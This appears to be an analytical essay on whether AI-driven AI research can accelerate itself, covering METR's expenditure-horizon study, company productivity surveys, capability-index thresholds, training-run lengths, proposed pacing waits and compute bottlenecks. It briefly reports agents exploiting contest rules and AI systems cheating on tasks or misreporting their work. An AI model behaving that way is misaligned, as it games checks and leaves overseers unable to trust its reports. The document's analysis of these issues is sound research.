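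How well AI systems choose what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic had its models suggest a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

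### Agents against human optimisers

A better test would start from code that people have already heavily improved, and would count what the AI and the human experts each spend. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure for this, the *expenditure horizon*, which is the budget at which an AI agent and human experts make equal progress on a problem. The agent does better on smaller budgets, but the experts overtake it beyond that point.

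Suppose people can speed up a program by 1% for every $2,500. An agent gets the first 1% for $500 but never gets past 1.2%. At $1,000 the agent is well ahead, since people would have gained only 0.4% for the same money. At $3,000 people have also reached 1.2%, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000.

METR applied the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the shortest time on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Some of their methods are useful elsewhere. For example, Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training, began in the speedrun and is now widely used.

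To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two prolific contestants. They recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. Most of their time went into ideas that failed. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record. The model's estimates were lower, so METR scaled them up to match the contestants' memories and settled on 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. This figure leaves out the contestants' computing costs, which were only $3,000 to $4,000 each across all their records.

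The price of a 1% speedup hardly changed as the record time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In Jones's equation, that would mean a β of about zero, so ideas did not get harder to find as speed doubled. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The estimate also leaves out research that contestants borrowed from published papers.

METR then ran agents based on six models, starting from the 78th record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 H100 chips and could spend about $10,000 over five days, including the cost of the chips. The apparent speedups from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR re-ran their programs, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the largest final speedup, about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1% and a horizon of $2,300. At METR's price, $10,000 of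 human labour would have bought a speedup of about 4%.

The agents' gains leveled off as spending rose because they kept looking for the same kinds of improvement. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, most of them new combinations of a few settings. METR explains this with a model of apple picking in which agents can reach only the low branches. One agent quickly strips them, leaving nothing for a second, so doubling the spending does not double the gain. People pick more slowly but can reach higher branches. The agents may also have found fewer improvements because AI had already helped set at least one earlier record.

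Some of the gains were also of doubtful value. One change stopped training at the first check where the model reached the target, which exploits the contest's rules more than it improves the training method. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

METR's set-up was probably wasteful, since experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. But a cheaper set-up would not raise the horizon much. If Opus 4.8 had reached its 1.5% for almost nothing, people would still have caught up at $3,750. The price of human labour matters more:

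| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Even the highest of these figures is small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human labour that METR estimates went into the speedrun. METR concluded that agents working alone had so far had minimal effect on the speedrun's progress. That conclusion may not hold for newer models, because the best models' horizon rose from zero to several thousand dollars within about a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since. The study also tested agents alone, whereas most researchers at AI companies work with them.

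### What the companies report

The best-known figure for the output of people working with AI comes from Anthropic, which polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI, on work they would have done anyway. Anthropic published the result in April in the model's system card, the report that accompanies a release.

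Anthropic itself expects the true figure was somewhat lower. People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that the public could not tell what the company meant by the figure or how seriously it had run the survey. Anthropic has since published more about the method. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) recommended larger samples and different framing for the company's internal surveys.

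Anthropic also counts code. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who notes that some colleagues disagree, worked out what this implies. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and coding and other work have an elasticity of substitution of one, output rises with the square root of the code:

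8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The assumed elasticity has little effect on the uplift, which is between 2.7 and 3 whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 2. At 0.5, programming must have become about 23 times faster to produce eight times the code, and researchers would have moved much of the time saved to other work. At 2, programming would have become only about five times faster, but researchers would now spend most of their time on it.

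The quality of the code matters more. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as wordy as before, and AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the uplift drops to about 2. Some of the new code is also for tools that nobody would have written by hand. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5.

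All of these figures are for researchers' labour, but research also needs experiments. Kwa cites a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt that the speed of research is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. With compute fixed, an uplift of 2.8 then speeds up research by a factor of about 1.8, and doubling the speed takes an uplift of 3.5. By this formula, Anthropic's survey figure of 4 would mean research was moving 2.1 times as fast. Yet in the same system card, the company described the acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling. Either the survey figure is too high or experiments hold research back more than the formula allows, and both explanations are plausible.

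A third figure is the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic reports that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, according to its September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. If the share is measured in the time people would have needed, and AI did not help with the remaining 74%, the work would take 74% as long, a speedup of about 1.35. The real speedup could be larger, because AI does help with the rest, or smaller, if AI takes on work that people would have skipped.

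The share of OpenAI's research compute that goes to internal coding inference has risen 100-fold. This figure measures how OpenAI allocates its compute, not the results. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%, but it could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. The increase does suggest that OpenAI values the work, since it could have used the same chips for experiments.

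Chan and colleagues also list weaknesses that these figures don't show. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, and AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misreport what they did.

### Comparing the uplift with the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues turn this evidence into a rough test of whether the loop is strong enough to sustain acceleration. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and multiply three quantities:

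- the returns to research, which they put at 1
- the extra research effort from each additional ECI point
- the number of ECI points from each unit increase in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, which they put at 6.5

The loop accelerates if the product is more than one. Only the second quantity is unknown, so Cunningham and colleagues solve for the value it needs:

1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

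To meet the condition, a model that scores one point higher would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet it if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual value, they start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside Claude Code, its coding agent. At that time there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. If uplift went from 1 to 4 over those 16 points, each point was worth

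ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9%. To see what that means for the loop, suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles. That adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points. At 15% a point, research effort also doubles, which is just enough to keep up the pace. At 9% it rises by only 48%, and progress slows.

The 9% estimate relies on some generous assumptions. It treats a fourfold rise in each person's output as a fourfold rise in research effort, although that effort also includes experiments. Using Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour lowers the estimate to about 5%, and also using Kwa's uplift of 2.5 lowers it to about 3%. The survey also asked about Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scores higher, the gain is spread over more points.

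But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models probably add more per point than the early ones did. Anthropic's engineers merged 2.5 times as much code as the old baseline in the last quarter of 2025, and eight times the baseline two quarters later. By Kwa's square-root rule, researcher uplift rose from 1.6 to 2.8 in those six months, a larger gain than in all the time before. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the return to be rising, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues judge that gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

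The threshold is no firmer than the 9%. The 15% assumes that efficiency and research effort both triple each year. If efficiency grew 10-fold, as Anson Ho guesses, the returns would be 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Faster growth in research effort pushes it back up, and effort may well be growing faster if other companies' use of AI agents is rising like OpenAI's. The table recalculates the threshold for different rates:

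| Yearly growth in efficiency | Research effort grows 3× | Research effort grows 5× | Research effort grows 10× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 15% | 23% | 32% |
| 6× | 9% | 14% | 20% |
| 10× | 7% | 11% | 15% |

The 7% threshold is probably too low, because its assumptions imply faster progress than has occurred. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency 10-fold, a slope of 6.5 implies a rise of about 25 ECI points a year. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and mid-2026, or about 12 a year. Matching that rate requires a slope of about 3, which puts the threshold back at 15%. If efficiency grows 3-fold a year instead, the same correction gives a slope of 4.6 and a threshold of about 22%. The slope of 6.5 may be too high because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a simple comparison across models attributes some of the gains from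 methods to compute.

Spending gives another way to estimate the return per point. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under some assumptions, the return equals the share of the research budget spent on running AI models, multiplied by a factor that older estimates put at 0.15 to 0.3. For the return to reach 15%, a developer would have to spend at least half its research budget on running models. In 2024, most of the money went to staff and experiments.

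Most versions of the calculation therefore put the loop below the threshold, by a margin that depends on inputs no company has published. The most useful of these would be the rate of efficiency growth inside the companies and the split of their research spending between people, experiments and AI models.

### Has the overall pace changed?

If AI is speeding up research a great deal, models should be improving faster than they used to. The method behind the ECI can test this because it estimates capability from benchmark scores without assuming any trend over time. Ho and colleagues found that frontier models improved at a roughly constant rate up to late 2025, gaining 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale, which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

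In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its own version of the trend became steeper when it added Mythos Preview. The slope increased by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the choice of data and method, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the system card. Anthropic attributed the change to particular advances by human researchers, made "without meaningful assistance from the models then available", according to a passage quoted in a forum thread by andsoitis. By Anthropic's measure, its next model, Opus 4.7, was back within the margin of error of the old trend.

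Anthropic has an interest in this explanation, since a doubling in the pace of progress is a warning sign under its safety policy. But the size of the bend supports it. If AI made research 1.8 times as fast, and efficiency growth rose in proportion from 3-fold a year, training compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year. Effective compute, and with it the ECI, would therefore grow only about a third faster. AI assistance on that scale could not have made the trend 1.86 times as steep, let alone 4.3 times.

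By the same arithmetic, a real speedup would be hard to spot. If the ECI normally rises by about 12 points a year, growing one third faster would put it one point above the trend after three months, and Opus 4.7 was about that far from the trend.

Anthropic also points to METR's time horizons, which now double about every four months instead of every seven. That change may have come too early for AI research assistance to explain it. In Anthropic's examples, the horizon rose from 4 minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to about 90 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later, and to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. It grew about 22-fold in the first year and 8-fold in the second, so for these three models the faster growth came before coding agents were widely used. The spread of reinforcement learning starting in 2024 is a more likely cause.

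The trend could also steepen for other reasons, such as larger training runs or benchmarks that happen to suit the newest training methods. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI may first speed up progress on narrow capabilities, such as optimising code, where a program can check the result. A score built from benchmarks could then rise faster even if models kept improving at the same pace on work that is harder to check.

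Anthropic's latest risk report as of August 2026 described signs of acceleration in its models' ability to do automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company said AI made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. SiliconANGLE quoted the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before.

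## Training time and the length of each round

A new model cannot speed up research until its developer has trained it, which takes months. The equations for the loop's strength leave out this delay, but the real loop runs in rounds. Each round lasts from one AI system to the successor it helped to build. Ord calls this length of time the *generation time*, by analogy with population growth and nuclear chain reactions.

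### Time and cost

The time that a training run takes is

time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

A training run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, would take about 58 days on 100,000 chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ FLOP per second after allowing for utilisation. Together the chips would perform 10²⁰ FLOP per second and finish in 5 million seconds. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's chips sustained a little over half that speed, so 100,000 of them would have needed about 102 days.

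The number of chips changes the time but not the cost. With 200,000 chips, the same run takes 29 days and still uses 139 million chip-hours, which cost about $278 million at $2 an hour. A cheaper rental contract lowers the cost but not the time, while a method that halves the FLOP halves both. When the hardware is fixed, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, a faster run is also cheaper.

A developer that finds a compute multiplier of 2 can therefore train a better model in 58 days or the same model in 29. Under Premise 3, it will choose the better model, so the saving makes the next round more productive but no shorter.

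More chips can shorten a run only up to a point. In each training step, the chips process a batch of text and adjust the model's parameters, and the next step starts from the adjusted model. Extra chips allow larger batches, but beyond some size the additional text barely improves each adjustment, so the number of steps doesn't fall in proportion. Utilisation also falls as more chips have to exchange data.

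Reinforcement learning has a stricter limit. In each step, the model attempts a set of tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the model is adjusted before the next step. Language models write one token after another, so more chips would allow more attempts per step but wouldn't make the steps any shorter. If an attempt is 100,000 tokens long and the model writes 100 tokens a second, each attempt takes about 17 minutes, and 1,000 steps in sequence take almost 12 days. If an attempt takes eight hours, as it might on a long software task, 300 steps take 100 days. Developers can overlap the steps by letting a slightly outdated copy of the model keep working, though its attempts are then less useful. Reinforcement learning could take longer in each round as developers train models on longer tasks.

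### How long rounds take now

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, put a frontier training run at about three months and the gap between frontier models at one to two years. The press estimate for GPT-6 Astra assumed a training run of 90 to 120 days. Epoch AI fitted a trend to 38 large language models released since 2020 and found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year. An accelerating loop needs rounds to get shorter, but the training part of each round has been getting longer.

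Releases, by contrast, have become much more frequent. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counted flagship models from seven companies and found that the average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 14 days in 2025. The companies released 23 more in the first half of 2026, or about one every eight weeks each. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) left out minor versions and still found faster releases at Anthropic and OpenAI, which released six and five major models respectively in the year to June 2026. It cautions that more funding, or a decision to ship more often, would produce the same pattern.

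Many of these releases did not involve a new base model, the product of pre-training. According to Jordamøn (2026) in the monthly newsletter *The AI Landscape*, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, was the first model OpenAI had trained from scratch since GPT-4.5, which came out 14 months earlier. OpenAI made the versions in between by further training an existing base model.

Anthropic seems to work in a similar way. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* tested models on news from each day to find where their knowledge stops, and concluded that the Anthropic models from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5 all came from one run, which it dated to late December 2025. The date is uncertain because the method assumes that a model's training data end at about the time its pre-training does. The same method puts the end of pre-training for GPT-5.6's base model in late February 2026, but the newsletter's April issue,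 AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026), reported that the older GPT-5.5 finished pre-training only in late March. Developers probably stop collecting data some time before a run ends.

Release dates also don't show when a model starts helping with research, which is the date that matters for the loop. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, but its staff were already using Mythos Preview when the company surveyed them in March. An outsider counting from the public release would have got the length of the round wrong by months.

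### The longest run worth doing

A developer that wants the best possible model by a certain date has to decide when to start training. Starting later allows better chips and methods but leaves less time for the run. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) works out the best compromise.

Suppose that chips and methods together improve at a rate g, in natural logarithms per year, and that a run keeps the ones it started with. A run of L years that ends on the chosen date then delivers effective compute proportional to

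L × e^(−gL)

The first factor is the time available, and the second is the penalty for using technology that is L years old by the end. Making the run slightly longer raises the first factor by a fraction 1/L for each unit of time added and lowers the second by a fraction g. The two cancel when

L = 1/g

Beyond a certain length, a training run delivers less than a shorter run that starts later, with better chips and methods, and ends at the same time. If chips and methods improve 3-fold a year, their continuous growth rate g is ln 3, or 1.10, and the longest worthwhile run is 1/g years, or about 11 months. At 10-fold a year, it is about 5 months. Faster progress therefore shortens runs, even if nobody finds a way to train the same model more quickly.

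| Yearly improvement in chips and methods together | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|
| 1.35× (chips alone) | 40 months |
| 3× | 11 months |
| 4× (chips 1.35×, methods 3×) | 8.6 months |
| 10× | 5 months |
| 100× | 2.6 months |

Epoch AI's updated estimate of the longest worthwhile run is 8.6 months, with a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If runs keep lengthening at the current rate, Epoch AI expects them to reach this limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. If they grew at the same rate from Davidson's figure of three months in early 2025, they would not reach it until spring 2028. The limit could also fall. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. If methods improved 9-fold a year instead of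 3-fold, which is twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, the longest worthwhile run would fall to 4.8 months.

Developers can stop well short of the limit and still get most of the benefit. By the formula above, a run half as long as 1/g delivers 82% of the maximum effective compute, and a run a quarter as long delivers 53%. A shorter run also reaches customers sooner, and leads over rivals have become shorter. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after March 2023, and no later model has led for as long, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). For a company competing with rivals, the best length is probably well under 1/g.

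The assumption that a run keeps its original chips and methods is the weakest part of the derivation, because developers can save a half-trained model and continue on new hardware. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a version in which developers use more chips as their budget grows but keep their original methods. With the team's 2022 growth rates, the longest run in this version is 10.2 months. With Epoch AI's newer rates for chips and methods, and spending on final runs growing 2.4-fold a year, it is about 7 months.

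The limit would loosen further if developers could also change methods partway through a run. One commenter on a forum copy of *The longest training run* expected many runs to continue through such upgrades. Another pointed to OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota 2, whose design OpenAI kept changing during training. A new agent later trained from scratch with the final design needed only about 20% as much training. Upgrading a model as it trains can therefore waste most of the compute, although the second attempt benefited from knowing which design would work.

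Chips also improve in jumps. Nvidia releases a new generation every year or two, so delaying a three-month run by a few weeks usually gains nothing. And a company that owns its chips can use them for something else after the run, which makes a short run on many chips cheaper than the derivation implies.

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, from 2023, compared the theory with 95 training runs. The longest lasted six months, within all but the tightest of the proposed limits. However, the runs used chips that were on average 2.5 years old, which roughly doubled the cost of each FLOP, and the researchers who answered its questions did not plan around future hardware. The limit may still hold, but there is little sign that developers calculate it when setting their schedules. Here, the limit is mainly useful for showing whether faster progress tends to lengthen or shorten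 runs.

### Why growth without limit needs ever shorter rounds

If returns to research are above one, efficiency in the continuous equations becomes infinite by a particular date. Ord shows that this result depends on having no delay. If every round takes at least a week, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so efficiency on that date is also finite, however quickly the gains grow.

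Ord proves that when the loop runs in separate rounds, growth without limit by a finite date requires two things:

- The lengths of infinitely many rounds add up to a finite time.
- The gains from those rounds add up to more than any fixed amount.

For infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time, they have to shrink fast enough that their total length is finite. If they take a year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, the total eventually passes any number of years, though it needs more than 12,000 rounds to pass ten. If they shrink slightly faster, so that round n takes 1/n^1.01 years, infinitely many rounds take about 101 years. The condition on the gains is much easier to meet, since even gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to a total with no upper bound.

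However large the gains from each round, capability can't become infinite in a finite time unless the rounds shorten quickly enough. In one of Ord's examples, each round multiplies capability by 2 raised to the power of its current level, but the rounds shrink only as 1/n, so capability stays finite at any given time. In another, the gains shrink as 1/n and the rounds as 1/n^1.01, and capability becomes infinite in a finite time.

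Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described the best-known case in 1985. Suppose that the speed of computers doubles every two years, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year. The third takes six months, and the total approaches four years:

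2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

After ten doublings, only a day and a half of the four years is left. The 21st doubling takes one minute. An AI might think fast enough to design a new generation of chips in a minute, but no factory could make them that quickly. Ord adds that Moore's law has needed ever more labour and capital, which the example leaves out. The argument doesn't require speeds to double, though. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, found that speeds rising with the square of the generation number would be enough, but speeds rising in proportion to it would not.

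If a new generation can't take less than three months, the first four doublings still take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, and every later one takes three months. Progress accelerates for almost four years, then settles into steady exponential growth of 16-fold a year.

When rounds have a fixed length, growth is steady only if each round multiplies capability by the same factor. If the factor rises, growth accelerates, although capability stays finite. Suppose rounds take 100 days and the gains are 2-fold, 4-fold and 16-fold. The doubling time falls from 100 days to 50 and then to 25, while the generation time stays the same. For this reason, Ord warns against using the doubling time to judge whether growth is heading for infinity.

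Ord finds a constant factor quite plausible and sketches what an intelligence explosion might look like in that case. Progress starts at the pace of human research, speeds up as AI systems shorten the rounds, continues at a steady machine pace once the rounds stop getting shorter, and levels off as improvements run out. A steady pace could still be dangerous, because if AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

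Some loops have far shorter rounds than pre-training does. An AI agent can rewrite its own *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Ord expects such loops to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Recent releases suggest that rounds of intermediate length are more productive, since OpenAI got more than a year of better models by further training an existing base model. These improvements may shorten the average round considerably, but each base model can probably support only a limited number of them.

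### Retraining from scratch

In theory, then, the time needed for training doesn't stop progress from accelerating, as long as developers can keep shortening it. Davidson's note is about how much training time would slow progress once AI does all the research. That depends on whether developers use efficiency gains to train better models or to shorten training runs.

Davidson estimates, very roughly, that efficiency has to double five times before the pace of software research doubles. In Jones's equation, that corresponds to returns to research of 1.25 if researchers never duplicate each other's work. To double the pace of the whole loop, the developer must also halve retraining time, which it can do by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model on half the compute. The loop then needs six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an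 extreme case where one doubling was enough, retraining would raise the number to two.

A minimum training time is most likely to slow progress in the fastest scenarios, which are also the ones that worry people most. Each halving of the run comes with six doublings of efficiency, a 64-fold gain, so efficiency would have risen a million-fold by the time runs had shrunk from 100 days to 10. Progress might well have stopped for other reasons by then. In the extreme case, the same reduction takes only a 100-fold gain.

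The calculation assumes that runs become shorter gradually as research speeds up, and that more chips in parallel can always replace time. Davidson also built a simple simulation in which automation arrives suddenly, while training still takes 100 days. In it, half of the compute goes to research and the other half to continuous training. The table gives the number of months from full automation until efficiency becomes infinite in the model:

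| Doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

With an initial run of 100 days, retraining makes the process take more than three times as long, a far bigger delay than 20%. Which result is more relevant depends on what developers do before full automation. They have been lengthening their runs so far, which makes the simulation's assumption look more realistic. The simulation may even be too optimistic, because it accumulates training compute in one continuous run, while a developer that retrained from scratch would lose the compute it had already used.

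However, Forethought points out that some improvements, such as making a model cheaper to run, need no retraining. Its longer report on automated research cites an analysis in which individual techniques applied after training, such as better prompting and fine-tuning, often improved performance on particular tasks as much as five times the compute would. A developer would probably alternate between these quick improvements and occasional new base models, which would put the delay between those in the simulations with and without retraining.

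Both versions still require training runs to keep getting shorter. If runs stop shrinking at some minimum length, the infinities in the table disappear, and progress accelerates for a while, then continues at a fast pace limited by that minimum.

### Imposed and reported generation times

Developers can also lengthen the rounds deliberately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before using it for research on more capable ones. He proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. Global News reported that Anthropic had also moved the start of its next pre-training run from November to January.

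By Ord's theorem, any fixed wait rules out growth without limit in finite time. How much it slows growth before then is a separate matter. Suppose that each generation doubles efficiency, that training takes 58 days, and that the next run starts as soon as the wait is over:

| Wait after each run | Generation time | Growth in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 days | 78× |
| 14 days | 72 days | 34× |
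| 60 days | 118 days | 9× |
| 90 days | 148 days | 6× |

The example exaggerates the effect, because research would continue during the wait with people and older models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations might take AI from the start of full self-improvement to the point of greatest danger. The wait would add only 84 days over those six generations, while the legal requirement that Amodei proposed would add a year to a year and a half. The objection is hard to answer on those assumptions, although Amodei calls the rule a first small step and says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

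Ord proposes that governments consider requiring frontier developers to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning. The growth rate of capability alone doesn't show whether growth is heading for infinity by some date or merely speeding up. For example, if monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and the pattern continued, capability would still be finite on every date. A record of generation times would show whether the rounds were getting shorter and how close they were to any minimum.

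Someone would need to check such reports. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its next run, and nobody outside will see when it begins. The company's share prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month, and there is some reason to believe this because a false statement there would carry legal risk. Generation times are also harder to define than start dates, since a developer improves several models at once and a half-trained one may already be helping with research. A regulator could begin with three dates for each model: when training started, when it ended, and when the developer's own researchers first used the result.

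## Whether efficiency research can go on without more compute

Even with shorter rounds and unlimited AI researchers, a developer would still have to test its ideas on chips. Suppose it has 10,000 chips for experiments, and a fair test of one new training method takes 100 of them for a day, so it can test 100 methods a day. If AI agents multiply its research staff by ten, the staff will propose ten times as many methods, but the developer can still test only 100 a day. The extra researchers speed up progress only if they find ways to use fewer chips per discovery, such as testing on smaller models, stopping bad runs early or rejecting more ideas without a test.

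Sceptics expect those savings to run out. Ideas also get harder to find, so each further gain takes more tests. Progress on a fixed stock of chips would then slow, however many AI researchers the developer could run. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls this the best objection to the idea that progress could accelerate on fixed hardware, but he is not convinced by it.

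### Labour and compute in one formula

Economists make the objection precise with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If research effort R depends on experimental compute E and research labour L, the general formula is

R = [γ × E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ is compute's share, so when E and L both equal 1, adding 1% more compute raises research effort by γ%. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes E^γ × L^(1−γ). In the table, γ is one half, compute stays at 1 and labour increases.

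| Research labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 1.6× | 2× | 2.25× |
| 10× | 1.8× | 3.2× | 4.3× |
| 100× | 1.98× | 10× | 30× |
| 1,000× | 2× | 32× | 266× |

The three columns are close together for a fourfold increase in labour, about what Anthropic's staff reported in their survey, but very far apart for a 1,000-fold increase, which full automation might bring.

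Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into Jones's equation. They asked when progress would accelerate on a fixed stock of chips once AI could fully replace human researchers. In terms of the returns to research, λ/β, the conditions are:

- If σ is above 1, the returns must exceed one.
- If σ is exactly 1, the returns multiplied by (1 − γ) must exceed one.
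- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as methods improve.

Whitfill and Wu find a negative β fairly implausible, because it would mean a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI. In this model, an elasticity below one therefore practically rules out self-sustaining acceleration, however high the returns.

The middle case is also demanding. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute takes 59–75% of the money that developers spend on research, and they set γ at two thirds. At an elasticity of one, that cuts every estimate of the returns to a third, which puts all of theirs below one. The computer vision estimate of 1.44, for example, drops to 0.48. They also estimate the returns from OpenAI's own growth between 2022 and 2025. In natural logarithms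 per year, compute spending grew by about 1.3 and staff by 0.85, while efficiency across the industry grew by 1.1:

1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

A third of that is about 0.3. To accelerate on fixed chips, a developer with this split of spending would need returns above three.

### What companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. A company that keeps its costs down will use more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, and σ measures how much more:

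ln(E/L) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. Then σ is 1 if a company responds by doubling its compute per researcher, 2 if it quadruples it, and 0 if it leaves it unchanged.

Over the decade, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, was 2.58. If that estimate is right, each can easily replace the other, and a shortage of chips would not stop the feedback loop.

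Whitfill and Wu suspected that useful experiments may have to grow along with frontier models, which this version doesn't account for. An experiment 1% the size of a 10²⁴ FLOP training run takes 10²² FLOP, and one 1% the size of a 10²⁶ FLOP run takes a hundred times as much. They therefore replaced compute in the formula with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute.

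This reverses the price trend. If the price of compute halves while the largest run grows a hundredfold, a near-frontier experiment becomes 50 times as expensive. Researchers' pay rose much less. If researchers could easily replace experiments, companies should have hired more of them and run fewer experiments per researcher. The data suggest that companies kept paying for experiments instead, and the estimate of σ became −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

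The result does not depend on how small a useful experiment can be, as long as its size stays a constant fraction of the largest training run. A company that can learn from runs a thousandth the size of its largest can do 1,000 experiments with the compute it would otherwise need for one. But the number of experiments rises further only if the company's research compute grows faster than its training runs.

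Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates in several ways:

| Data or method | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Another way of pricing compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences on pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

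They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case. That description is too generous for the fifth row, where the first estimate falls slightly below the critical value of one.

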